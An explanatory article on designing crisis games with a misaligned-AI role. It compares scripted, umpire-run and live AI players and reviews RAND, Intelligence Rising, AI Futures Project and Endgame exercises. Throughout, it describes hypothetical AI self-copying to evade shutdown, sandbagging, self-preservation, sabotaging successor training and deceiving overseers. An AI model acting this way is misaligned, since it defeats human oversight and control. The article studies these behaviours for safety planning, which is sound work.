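# Playing the part of a misaligned AI in crisis games

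## What crisis games are and why some include an AI player

A crisis game is an exercise in which people take roles in an unfolding emergency and make decisions that change what happens next. Armed forces, emergency services, businesses and aid organisations use them to train staff and test plans. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) traces the modern form to Prussia in the 1820s, where an officer named von Reiswitz and his son devised a *Kriegsspiel*, or wargame. The chief of the general staff brought it into the army after a demonstration in 1824. Crisis games have since spread beyond battles to company mergers, cyberattacks and, from about 2018, advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

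In many games about AI, the players are presidents, ministers and heads of companies who argue over the AI. Some games add an AI role, whose player decides what the AI system does. The person or team in this role is called the AI player. If a language model, the kind of AI that powers chatbots such as ChatGPT, fills the role, it is called a language-model player. The AI player usually receives private goals, which may conflict with everyone else's.

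### One turn of a game

In one invented game, five people sit round a table and play the US president, a security adviser, the head of an AI company, the company's safety chief and the Chinese foreign minister. Each has read a brief, which is a set of private instructions on what their character wants, knows and can do. The company head, for instance, has read that the firm will run out of money if its main product goes offline for a month.

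The umpire, also called the facilitator, game master or control cell, is the person or group that runs the game and decides what the players' actions lead to. The umpire opens by describing the situation: an AI system that manages the company's computers has copied itself onto rented servers in two other countries. The players have half an hour to talk, some of them privately, and to act. The president orders the company to shut the system down. The company head agrees aloud but tells the umpire in a note that the firm will keep one copy running. The foreign minister offers help with the servers abroad but wants something in return. The umpire then rules on the results. The copies in the United States stop, one of the foreign copies does not, and a journalist has heard about the note. A week passes in the story, the umpire describes the new situation, and the next turn begins.

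The jump in time between turns makes players face the consequences of their decisions. Its length depends on the subject. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises at the research organisation RAND whose two turns are one week apart. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes early role-plays in which a turn stood for one or two years.

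Deciding the outcome of an action is called adjudication, and the UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes four ways of doing it. In free adjudication, the umpire relies on professional judgement. Rigid adjudication follows fixed rules and data, often with dice. In semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire starts from the rules but may overrule them, and in consensual adjudication, the players and the umpire agree on the outcome. Whether that one foreign copy survives might therefore depend on the umpire's knowledge of cloud computing, or on a die roll and a table in a rulebook. The handbook warns that an umpire can become the "dominant player". This risk is especially high in games about future AI, since nobody can check a ruling against events that have not happened. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that the results of their free-form games depended heavily on the facilitator's view of the world.

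The invented game is a tabletop exercise, a crisis game that people play mainly by discussion around a table, usually in a few timed turns. Emergency planners use the term more loosely. In *Exercise Descriptions*, a guide from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the simplest tabletop has a story that never changes, and the group works through a list of problems. In more advanced ones, the designers move the story forward with messages they prepared in advance, such as a simulated phone call or a video. Such a message is a scripted event, which the designers write before the game and announce whatever the players do. Scripted events keep a game on its subject and let several groups face the same problem, but if there are too many, the players' choices stop mattering.

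### Misalignment and loss of control

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. It need not be hostile to anyone. Suppose a bank installs software to manage its telephone queue and gives it one target, a shorter average wait. The software meets the target by cutting off the callers who have waited longest, so customers cannot get through. Unintended goals can be harder to see in today's most capable systems, because developers do not write the goals in directly. They train a system on vast numbers of examples and on scores for its behaviour, and any goals it ends up with result from that training. Some developers publish a model specification, a statement of how their AI should behave and whose instructions it should follow, but training may not produce what the statement describes. Good behaviour does not prove that a system has the intended goals,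 since a system with unintended goals might follow orders for as long as doing so serves those goals.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The bank still has control of its telephone queue, because someone will notice the complaints and switch the software off. It could lose control if the software had copied itself elsewhere or hidden what it was doing, or if the bank could no longer operate without it. The RAND scenario is an extreme version, with uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and taking over factories. Much smaller failures of containment have already occurred. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, the host Sebastian Mallaby refers to OpenAI's admission that two of its models escaped from their testing environment. Such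 an escape is a warning sign, but it is far less serious than a system that nobody can stop.

### Playing the opponent

In the invented game, the umpire decided what the AI did. Military gamers have long preferred to have someone other than the umpire play the enemy. Peter Perla, a historian of wargaming, includes this in his definition of a wargame, which Wargame Developments' *Wargaming* reproduces. He says the decisions that drive the game come from players "representing the opposing sides". By convention the enemy is red. The UK Ministry of Defence calls the players who act as the opposing force the red cell, and reserves "red team" for a group that challenges an organisation's plans and assumptions. Outside the armed forces, people commonly say "red team" for both, and in AI the phrase also covers people who attack a system to find its faults.

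William McCarty Little of the US Navy wrote in 1912 that the power of wargames lay in "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room", waiting for mistakes. A sixth player who joins the invented game as the AI could be such an enemy. This player might hear that the president is considering a shutdown and move the copies before the order comes. Asked to help find them, the player might report the location of every copy but one, then send the company head's secret note to the press, a move that no designer had thought of. A scripted event can imitate any one of these moves, but only if the designers guessed beforehand what the humans would do. *Wargaming AGI Development* (Blough, 2022) quotes a military wargamer as saying that fighting another person, unlike fighting a scenario, brings out confusion and uncertainty.

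The practice has some historical support. Between 1942 and 1945 a British naval unit, the Western Approaches Tactical Unit, gamed submarine attacks on convoys. Players who commanded the escort ships viewed the board through a screen that hid the submarines' tracks. In its first games, the unit took the German side and considered how a submarine might best approach a convoy at night. It concluded, correctly, that the submarines were slipping in among the supply ships and using them as cover.

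In a 1950 speech to the US Naval War College, Admiral Chester Nimitz said the college had gamed the war with Japan so often that nothing in it came as a surprise except the kamikaze attacks. He was complimenting his hosts five years after the victory, not carefully measuring how well the games had predicted the war. Still, officers who could imagine almost every Japanese manoeuvre did not imagine pilots who planned to die. This looks like mirror-imaging, the assumption that an opponent reasons and values things as one does oneself.

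Avin and colleagues cite more systematic evidence from forecasting research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that experts and novices alike were poor at predicting decisions in a conflict when they only imagined themselves in the other person's position. Groups that acted out the roles and dealt with one another came much closer to what the real parties had decided. That is a good reason to give an opponent its own player. But the roles in those conflicts were human, so the result doesn't show how well a person would stand in for an AI.

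### What makes an AI harder to play than a government

A retired diplomat who plays the Chinese foreign minister can draw on decades of speeches and treaties, and on personal acquaintance with people in the job. There is no such record for an AI that nobody has built yet, and even its makers might be unable to supply one, because they may not know what its goals are. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in an exercise by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Adler shares the organisers' belief that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, and a roll of the dice decided what his character valued. Players on the human side also lack information about the AI's goals. At RAND, where participants included current and former US officials, Smith and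 colleagues report that the rogue AI did not communicate and that players had to judge its goals and psychology for themselves. The players wanted a better understanding of what might motivate such a system.

An AI may also become more capable than the person playing it. A colonel can think about as well as the enemy general he plays, but no one can think as well as a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in almost every field. Adler says the plans he made in the role were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's would have been. Designers can partly make up for this by stating a capability level, which is how good the AI is at a kind of task at a given moment in the game. If the game rates the AI as a superb hacker, its player can announce a break-in without knowing how to carry it out, and the umpire can let it succeed. The player still has to plan how to use the stolen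 files. The AI's capability can be as uncertain as its goals, because it might be sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its real ability to look harmless.

A developer can also run thousands of copies of the same AI system at once, some used inside the company, some in government offices and others by the public. A government is made up of many people too, but it has a capital, a chain of command and someone who can sign a treaty. Whether the copies of an AI share a purpose or can contact one another depends on how people trained and instructed them and how their machines are connected. An agreement with one copy may not bind the rest, and switching one off leaves the others running. The AI player therefore has to know whether a decision applies to all the copies or just one, which someone playing a government seldom has to consider.

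### From games about AI to games with an AI player

The games that led to the AI role began in 2017, when Shahar Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, took part in a three-person role-play about the future of AI. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, it "did not end well". From 2018 he developed his own free-form role-plays, in which players could attempt anything and an expert facilitator narrated the results. These grew into a more codified game, Intelligence Rising. By the time Avin and colleagues published their paper, they had run more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants each. The roles they list include generals, technology companies, think tanks and the European Union, but no AI. In their later eight-player version, AI is a tree of technologies that the players research by committing staff and rolling dice.

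Blough still had that arrangement in mind in March 2022, when he proposed wargames about the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across intellectual tasks. He wanted players to invest and negotiate, and wrote that "fighting the AGI really isn't the point".

The following year, *The Treacherous Turn is finished* (Kokotajlo, 2023) announced a tabletop role-playing game in which the players jointly play a misaligned AI and the game master runs the humans who oppose it. In the starter scenario, the AI earns points for expressions of human happiness, a target with the same flaw as the bank's average waiting time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had mentored the project early on, went on to lead the AI Futures Project.

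Some exercises from 2025 and 2026 include a player for the AI alongside those for governments and companies. The RAND games, which began in spring 2025, followed the older pattern and had no player for their rogue AI. In June 2025, Adler described in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* a session in which he played the AI, across the table from a US president and a chief of staff. One person next to him represented everyone who works on AI safety. His account is one player's recollection of one session, but *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an undated invitation from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance to a session of the AI Futures Project's game, confirms that the role is part of the design. It offers participants the roles of the US government, a leading AI company, China, the press and public, and "the AIs themselves".

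## Choosing between a scripted AI, an umpire-run AI and a live AI player

A crisis game can include an AI system without a player to control it. The designers can write its actions beforehand, or the umpire can make them up as the game goes on. Military gamers have the same options with a human enemy. *Wargaming. Practitioner's Guide*, a Polish handbook, presents one scenario about a rival country called RED in three forms. In the seminar game, players read a prepared story in three instalments and spend twenty minutes on each, working out what it means and what they would do. In the "1½-sided" form, the facilitator plays RED and decides its moves on the spot. In the two-sided form, a team plays RED.

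An AI in RED's place can be a scripted AI, an umpire-run AI or a live AI player. The three differ in who decides what the AI does, when that person decides, and what they know at the time.

### A scripted AI

A scripted AI acts only through events that the game's designers write before play begins, without knowing what the players will do. The players may argue for an hour about cutting off a data centre, but the designers have already decided the AI's next move.

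RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise worked this way. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, with different people each time. Each run lasted two hours and had two turns. The participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group was all officials, while the third had only one among its twelve people.

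In turn 1, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. After an expert briefing, the players discussed what to recommend to the president. Whatever they recommended, they would learn in turn 2 that the culprits were uncontrolled AI agents (programs that act on their own) "without known motives".

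The main finding was that the players' response depended on attribution, or who was behind the attack. If China was responsible, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks before it spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it in the same week. Players in every run therefore suggested that the government invest in tracing AI-enabled attacks quickly. They also looked for steps that made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

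The design partly explains this result. The designers hid the culprit in turn 1 and asked the players how to respond to the uncertainty, so attribution was likely to come up in all four runs. The players also thought that the best responses to the different suspects ruled one another out. That finding is more informative, although the designers had drafted the courses of action the players were discussing.

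The exercise could not show whether any response would have worked. In turn 2, every group wanted to attack the rogue AI, with ideas ranging from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. But the AI agents could not move to another data centre, retaliate or offer a truce. Players in one run pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications they needed to organise a response, yet nobody was there to forge a message from Beijing. Nobody planted false evidence in turn 1 either. The players lacked information because the designers had withheld it, which is an easier problem than being deceived by an opponent.

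RAND Europe used the same format for a crisis in which the AI was only a tool. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, RAND, July 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played Cabinet members over two turns. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting its own failure. In turn 2, an equally capable competing model appeared with few safeguards. It was open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run it, so the government's leverage over a single developer no longer helped.

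FlowGPT had no goals of its own, so an AI player would have had nothing to do, though someone might usefully have played the criminals. A script is enough to expose the kind of gaps in government that the game revealed. Officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they faced one or a routine problem. They also could not evaluate the model themselves and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks.

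### An umpire-run AI

An umpire who runs the AI decides its actions during the game, either between turns or as soon as a player does something that affects it. The umpire knows the AI's goals, if it has any, and every secret order the human players have given. If the president orders a shutdown, the umpire can have the AI copy itself elsewhere, and also decides whether the copying succeeds.

Intelligence Rising, the game that grew out of Shahar Avin's role-plays, comes close to this form, although its AI is a technology for most of the game. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. In the basic design, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team may take two policy actions, which can be anything the players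 think of, and chooses which AI research to fund. Teams commit to their moves without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator then resolves all the moves at once. Teams can keep some moves secret even after that. Scores for budget and for soft, hard and cyber power help the facilitator judge what succeeds.

This version's technology tree has two branches, each with several levels. One covers AI that handles language and models the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Applications of the technology bring "concerns", harmful consequences that the designers wrote in advance and that players can try to reduce. The fourth and highest level leads to either AGI, which in this game means an agent that pursues goals, or comprehensive AI services, a large collection of specialised systems with no single agent in charge. No team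 plays either system. The facilitator decides how safe the system is, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators did this somewhat differently.

Players may never be sure during the game whether the AI is safe. Avin and colleagues reproduce the final state of one of the earlier free-form games, set in 2035, in which someone has built AGI and sources' confidence that it is safe ranges from 25% to 75%. In a debrief after these games, the facilitator revealed any hidden facts, and players could object to rulings they thought were wrong.

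Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this arrangement. The three facilitators helped design the game and also wrote the paper, and they admit to "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". They recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks. They exchanged lessons between games, so their impressions are not independent. They filled in the form recording a game's events for only 17 of the 43 games. They also found it hard to rule on actions in real time, because players could try anything and the subject ranged from future AI research to relations between great powers.

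One of their results shows why the designer's influence matters. In most games, companies progressed faster than governments could plan for, but the designers had built the game so that this would happen unless governments acted early. The games can therefore show how players cope with that assumption without confirming that it is true. Likewise, if a facilitator believes that advanced AI will deceive its makers, the AI in that facilitator's games will probably do so.

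### A live AI player

A live AI player makes decisions during the game, as the other players do, and knows less than the umpire. The player starts with a private brief and then learns only what the AI could plausibly learn: public announcements, conversations it takes part in, and whatever the umpire says the AI has discovered by spying. The player tells the umpire what the AI attempts, and the umpire decides whether it works. The AI Futures Project's exercise has this kind of role.

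The two-sided game in *Wargaming. Practitioner's Guide* gives an idea of how much a live opponent can change the odds of success. Players who want to do something give up to three arguments for why it should succeed, then roll two dice. With no arguments, they need at least 7, which gives them a 58% chance. Each argument the controller accepts lowers the target by one, so three accepted arguments lower it to 4 and raise the chance to 92%. The opposing team can respond with up to three counterarguments, and each one the controller accepts cancels one of the original arguments. If all three are accepted, the chance falls back to 58%. The opponents cannot object to everything, because they lose a card they need for making objections whenever the controller rejects a counterargument.

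The human players might argue that they can shut the AI down because they control its power supply. The AI player could answer that the system moved to a rented data centre in the previous turn. An umpire might think of the same objection, but the AI player has a stake in finding it.

### What each form does well

| | Scripted AI | Umpire-run AI | Live AI player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction to players | None, apart from any alternatives the designers wrote | Whatever the umpire thinks of | Whatever the player thinks of and the umpire allows |
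| Secrecy | Good until someone reveals the story to future players | The umpire knows secrets that the AI should not | The player knows only what the AI could know |
| Repeatability | High | Low, especially with several umpires | Low, since each player makes different plans |
| Cost | Mostly the writing | An expert umpire at every session | An extra player, a brief and a private channel |
| Umpire's workload | Light | Heavy: invents the AI's moves and rules on them | Fairly heavy: rules on another set of secret moves |
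| Designer's influence | Complete, but on paper for anyone to inspect | Strong and hard to trace afterwards | Present in the brief and the rulings |

A script can't react to the players, which is an advantage when the exercise is about the humans, because every group faces the same events. If RAND had put a person in charge of the rogue agents, that person might have attacked hospitals in one run and lain low in another. If the two groups of officials then gave the president different advice, it would be hard to tell whether the difference came from the officials or from the AI's actions.

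Smith and colleagues hope to use later runs to find out which preparations help most. They may give players the ability to trace the attack quickly, or a version of the story with better protected infrastructure. Such comparisons require a stable script, but the team made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action across the first four runs as it gained experience.

With a scripted AI, the designers also don't have to invent a psychology for a system that doesn't exist. Officials in the first days of a real crisis might have no idea what the AI wanted, so leaving the attack unexplained is realistic. Scripted games take little effort to run. RAND's format needs at least ten participants, who don't have to prepare, and a deputy secretary who could never spare three days may be able to spare two hours. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the organisation has run hundreds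 of these simulations. But publishing the results spoils the surprise, because anyone who has read about Robot Insurgency knows who was behind the attack.

An umpire-run AI suits games in which AI is a changing part of the world and no single system is the opponent. In a game that covers several years, rival companies build one system after another, so for much of the game there is no particular AI to play, and a person in the role might have little to do in the early turns. An umpire can introduce a failure when a team has cut corners, respond to moves the designers didn't foresee, and keep the AI's abilities in line with the research the teams have paid for. An expert umpire may also portray the technology more accurately than a volunteer who has spent ten minutes with a brief.

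An umpire-run AI depends heavily on one person. Facilitators of Intelligence Rising found it difficult to keep track of events in online games, where players held parallel video chats and exchanged private messages. An umpire who also has to run an AI's secret plans will make mistakes, and players may suspect foul play when the AI anticipates an order they gave in secret. In the Polish 1½-sided game, the human players may use at most three of their capabilities per turn, while the facilitator can freely add new ones to RED's response. That flexibility is useful for teaching, but it makes a victory over RED hard to interpret. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention a partial remedy from military gaming, the white cell, which is one or more people explicitly assigned to adjudicate. Some games use one when players might doubt the facilitator's objectivity. A white cell could rule on the AI's moves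 while the umpire runs the AI, but the organisers would then need as many people as for a live AI player.

The best argument for a live AI player is the one McCarty Little made for a live enemy, that such an opponent waits for mistakes. If officials plan to isolate the infected data centres, the designers may have scripted one escape route and the umpire might think of another, but both have the rest of the game to look after, while the AI player can concentrate on the AI. This player can also make mistakes, such as believing a bluff or revealing the AI's intentions with a careless question, so the other players have a chance to outwit the AI. A script gives them that chance only if the designers have planned for it.

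A live AI player makes the game harder to run. The US Naval War College developed more games with two or more sides after 2008, and its war gaming chairman recalls in the foreword to Burns's *War Gamers' Handbook* that these and other complex games led the department to adopt web tools and new ways of moving and recording information. One AI player at a table doesn't need such elaborate systems, but someone still has to carry messages, remember what the AI has learned and hide its plans from the other players. The designers also still influence the role, because they write the brief and the umpire decides the limits of the AI's abilities.

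### Hybrids

A game can change from one form to another partway through. Even in the Polish two-sided game, the facilitator makes RED's opening move before the RED team makes any decisions. Designers could adapt Robot Insurgency in the same way, keeping turn 1 as written and giving a player control of the agents in turn 2. Every group would face the same attack, then find out whether its response worked against someone who could adapt. Only the first turns would remain directly comparable between groups.

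An umpire can also take over the AI late in the game. Intelligence Rising partly does this, since the facilitator rules on the safety of the most advanced systems only when a team has built one. An umpire could go further and play the finished system as a character who answers the company's questions, makes offers to governments and resists a shutdown. That way, no player sits idle for the first half of the game, and the AI becomes an independent actor when the story reaches that point.

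A late betrayal by the AI may look arbitrary, as if the umpire had decided that the humans must lose. The umpire can guard against this by writing down the AI's goals before the first turn and sealing the note until the debrief. The players can then judge whether the AI's earlier behaviour fitted those goals and whether they missed any clues. The umpire should also decide in advance what triggers the betrayal, for instance a company's decision to let the system act without human approval.

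A branching script is a more modest combination, in which the designers write several possible responses for the AI and the umpire picks the one that fits what the players have done. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compare the predetermined outcomes of short decision games to a Choose Your Own Adventure story, in which readers select from a limited set of paths. Branches let the AI react to the players to some extent and keep the runs fairly comparable, but they multiply quickly. Three possible responses in each of four turns produce 81 paths. Designers can reduce the number by letting branches rejoin, but the players' choices then matter less.

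### Choosing by the question

The organisers should first decide what question they want the game to answer. *Wargaming. Practitioner's Guide* advises fitting the type of game to the problem, but warns that no type is clearly the right one for a given decision and that a discussion among experts may sometimes be enough and cost less. Avin and colleagues cite the policy scholar Edward Parson's condition for using role-play at all, which is that the key outcomes should depend on the interacting decisions of several agents. The organisers can apply the same condition to the AI role by asking whether the answer to their question would change if the AI responded intelligently to what the humans did.

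Organisers should use a script when the AI's choices would not affect the answer to the game's main question. Who has the authority to close a private data centre, and which official should telephone Beijing, are questions about human institutions, and a clever AI would mostly take up time. An umpire should run the AI when the answer depends on how the technology develops and its side effects, but not on a sustained contest with one system, as in a game about how rivalry between two countries affects safety research. The AI needs its own player when the organisers want to know whether a plan would survive an opponent trying to defeat it, or whether people would notice that a helpful system was deceiving them.

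Organisers who are still unsure can list the three things the human players are most likely to do and ask two designers, separately, how the AI would respond to each. If the AI's responses do not affect what the organisers hope to learn, a script is enough. If they do and the designers largely agree, an umpire can decide the responses or choose them from prepared branches. If the designers give very different answers, a script would present one person's guess as the AI's behaviour, so it is better to have a live player play the AI and try to win.

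## Published exercises that give the AI its own player

Public accounts show roughly how two exercises from 2025 and 2026 worked in which people played the AI. The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise has about a dozen players, and in the best-described session one of them plays the AI. In The Endgame, a larger game by D. Scott Phoenix, about 40 people played in teams, and a team of three played the AI.

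Neither game seems to have a public rulebook. People who want to run the AI Futures Project's exercise must fill in a form on its website. In 2025 the project advertised for a developer in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*. One interested reader asked whether anyone had written up the exercise, since the website offered "precious little mechanical information". In a 2026 discussion of The Endgame, another reader was still hoping to see the rules. Public knowledge of both games therefore comes from organisers' announcements and from people who played. The announcements are fairly reliable on roles and timing, but give few details of how the AI player gives orders or keeps secrets.

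### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The organisers have run the exercise more than 30 times, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page. It takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists.

The exercise begins partway through the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI becomes so useful for building better AI that superhuman systems exist by the end of 2027. *AI 2027* credits about 25 earlier tabletop exercises as a source for its story.

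The version on the project's website opens in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human. China has stolen the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy, and now runs its own version. Research is speeding up on both sides.

The organisers start there because they consider April 2027 the last point when their forecast is close to a robust prediction. They think major governments are unlikely to intervene before then but will consider extreme moves afterwards. The date also helps the AI player. A weaker system might spend the first hour answering questions, but this one already matters to its company's research, so even a small act of sabotage could have consequences. Because of the theft, the organisers also have to decide whether the copy in China is the same character as the one in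 America.

The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertised what appears to be a later version, whose scenario begins in January 2028. In it, the leading American company has an AI that works like a remote employee, codes as well as the firm's best engineers, and matches human experts in a widening range of tasks. This AI is a weaker programmer than the one in the earlier version, but it has a broader job. Its player could plausibly have it advise a manager or draft a safety report, which gives it more ways to influence people.

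The later version divides the AI company into its leadership and its safety team, who can disagree if different people play them. A safety player who suspects the AI has to convince a chief executive who may be more worried about China, and the AI player can take advantage of their disagreement.

The facilitator, called "Reality", plays everyone without a player of their own, which in the Montréal session could include the Taiwanese government or a rival company. The facilitator also rules on contested actions, rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain. For example, the US government might try to sabotage the Chinese data centre that runs the stolen model. The attempt fails if the facilitator thinks the defences are far too strong, but if it could go either way, a dice roll determines the result. This is free adjudication with some luck added, since the facilitator still decides which outcomes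 are uncertain and what the odds are.

Participants are supposed to act as their characters realistically would, given what those characters know and want. The Montréal invitation describes the aim as building the most plausible future the group can. That differs from asking everyone to win, especially for the AI player, who has no precedents to follow. An AI player who wants to win would try a brilliant plan even if it seemed too far-fetched for the story, while one who wants realism might drop it, even though a real superintelligence could surprise people in just that way.

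A turn lasts about 30 minutes and covers one to three months. A session of three to four hours fits at most eight turns, and fewer once the facilitator has explained the game and led the closing discussion. Eight turns would cover eight months to two years. When a turn covers three months, the AI player has ten minutes to decide what the system does in each month, at a stage when the real system might be doing years' worth of human work.

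The organisers report, without giving counts, that most runs end with the development of superintelligence and that cyberattacks always happen. The AI sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes does not, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few runs have escalated to a world war. The starting position explains part of this pattern. Players have just learned that China stole the most valuable software in the world, so they naturally think of cyberattacks. Superintelligence is likely because the AI's abilities follow the pace of the forecast unless somebody manages to slow them down.

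### Steven Adler's session as the AI

Adler gives the fullest first-hand account of playing the AI. About a dozen people took part in his 2025 session, with a facilitator from the AI Futures Project. The organisers chose each participant to play a character with influence over AI, and expected them to draw on experience in fields such as AI and national security. Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, knew the kind of company that had built his character. The group hoped to reach a peaceful ending, or to learn something if it failed.

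A dice roll set his AI's values before any planning began. It could have given the AI human values, but the result was an AI that was not evil but would choose its own preservation over doing what was right for humanity if it had to choose between them.

This kind of misalignment is subtle and convenient to play. The AI has no reason to harm anyone as long as nobody threatens it. It can do an honest job if the company asks it to find flaws in its software, but once the president starts to discuss a shutdown, it has a motive to lie. Until then, an observer could easily take it for a safe system.

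Each round of Adler's session represented a few months, and his character became more capable as the rounds went on, including at training even more powerful AI systems. The company will want the AI to use that skill to build a successor, which may replace it. A player whose AI wants to survive then has to decide whether to do the work well, do it badly on purpose, or try to build a successor that will protect the older system. These options follow from one line about self-preservation and the normal business of an AI company, so the player can face interesting decisions without being an elaborate villain.

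Rolling dice to set the AI's values also keeps the human players from assuming that it is misaligned. If it were misaligned in every run, anyone who had heard about the game would try to shut it down in the first turn. Because it sometimes has good values, an early shutdown may mean losing a trustworthy system and giving a rival the lead. This only works if the human players don't know the result of the roll. The organisers still choose which values are on the list and how likely each one is.

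The session changed how Adler thought about AI risk, and he valued the role for showing him what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI. This is good evidence that the role can teach something to someone who already knows the subject well, but weaker evidence about AI itself. Adler already shared the organisers' doubts about controlling AI, and one afternoon with one roll of the dice cannot show how often such a system would win.

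An early warning does not guarantee that the humans will win either. A participant in another exercise based on *AI 2027* recalls in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* that the players unplugged servers around the world after the AI openly went rogue. They still lost because the shutdown took a few months.

### A faster version in Munich

The exercise has no public rulebook, so people who copy it have to fill in the gaps themselves. Parzival's *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)* is an invitation to a game in Munich that starts in May 2027, a month later than the version on the project's website. Players were to spend at least ten minutes with *AI 2027* at home. Each turn takes ten minutes and covers one month.

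The roles include Sam Altman, Xi Jinping, Elon Musk, *The New York Times* and two AI roles. One is "o5", which sounds like a future model in OpenAI's series that includes o1 and o3. The other is a "decentralized AI agent ecosystem", meaning many AI agents that no single organisation controls. A company's flagship model can therefore have different interests from the agents loose on the internet, and the humans might try to use one against the other.

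Munich's ten minutes for a one-month turn is very little time for either role, since two five-minute conversations leave no time to think. The Montréal format gives players half an hour to talk to the others and settle on a plan for the same month. A fast game covers more of the story, but it favours players whose next move is obvious, and the decentralised agents have no office, boss or public statements to suggest one.

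### The Endgame

The Endgame is closer to a megagame, a type of crisis game for dozens of players in which teams negotiate with one another. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, one game designer's account of playtesting it at an early preview in Berkeley, California, describes a three-round mixture of wargame and live role-play. Phoenix was about to present the game to AI executives at a conference, and the playtester understood that he would not run it again after that.

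Teams represented OpenAI, Anthropic, the US and Chinese governments, investors and others. Several teams, including "Capital", "The Public" and "The AI", had three members. The teams made deals and announced actions, and the game master decided what happened. OpenAI's players could simply announce a new model, for example, and China's could announce a cyberattack on the United States. No system of money, chips or staff limited how much a team could do in a round, so the limits were the players' imagination, their characters' motives and the game master's discretion.

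Phoenix needed rules that people could learn quickly, and the playtester acknowledges that he was short of time. As a result, players could not predict what the game master would allow. The players running a company might not know, for example, whether they could build chip factories in Texas and do something else in the same round. The problem was worse for the AI team, since players have at least a rough idea of what a company can do in a few months.

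The playtesters were also confused about what "The AI" was, including whether the three players represented an artificial superintelligence acting for itself or people misusing powerful AI models that they had jailbroken (tricked into ignoring their safety rules). Police can arrest criminals, and the company that made the model can try to block the jailbreak. But an autonomous system may have no members to arrest, and its maker may be unable to correct it. It might also want things that no criminal would ask for, such as a promise that nobody will retrain it.

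RAND's players also did not know whether people or an AI had attacked them, but RAND's designers had created that uncertainty on purpose and knew the answer. The uncertainty in The Endgame was accidental, and it makes the results hard to interpret. If a government negotiated with the AI team, an observer could not tell whether the government's players had decided to bargain with an AI or thought they were dealing with hackers.

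The list of teams may have contributed to the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic each had their own players, and "The AI" was a separate team. In reality, a powerful AI would probably start out inside one of those companies, running on its computers and under its instructions. A team that belongs to no company looks like an outside force, which most familiarly means a group of people with bad intentions. The AI Futures Project's exercise avoids this problem because its opening names the company that built the AI and describes what the system can do. One sentence in The Endgame's opening briefing, such as "The AI is a model that Anthropic trained and no longer controls", might have been enough.

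Like the AI team, "The Public" had a vague identity. Its three players complained and worried for two rounds, then seem to have attempted a coup against the US government, but the game ended before the outcome was decided. An earlier version had included the European Union, but its players found little to do. The game has only three rounds, so a team that spends two of them working out its purpose has one left to act. This can easily happen to an AI team, particularly if its members first have to agree on whether they are playing a machine.

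### Team size, secrecy and workload

Similar shares of the players represent the AI in both games, one of about 12 in Adler's session and three of about 40 in The Endgame. The AI may also have a similar number of parties to deal with. Adler faced about 11 other people, each with a separate role, and if every team in The Endgame had three members, there were about 13 teams, including the AI's. The main difference is that the three people playing the AI in The Endgame could divide the work of dealing with everybody else, while Adler had to do it alone.

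The AI player's work grows during the game. In the first turn of the AI Futures Project's exercise, the player may only have to decide how honestly to help with research. A few turns later, the player may be advising the company's leaders, planning for a successor and responding to a threatened shutdown, still with about 30 minutes per turn. The player is also getting tired by then, although the AI is supposed to be getting faster and cleverer. In a team of three, one person could talk to the companies and another to the governments while the third works out the plan with the game master.

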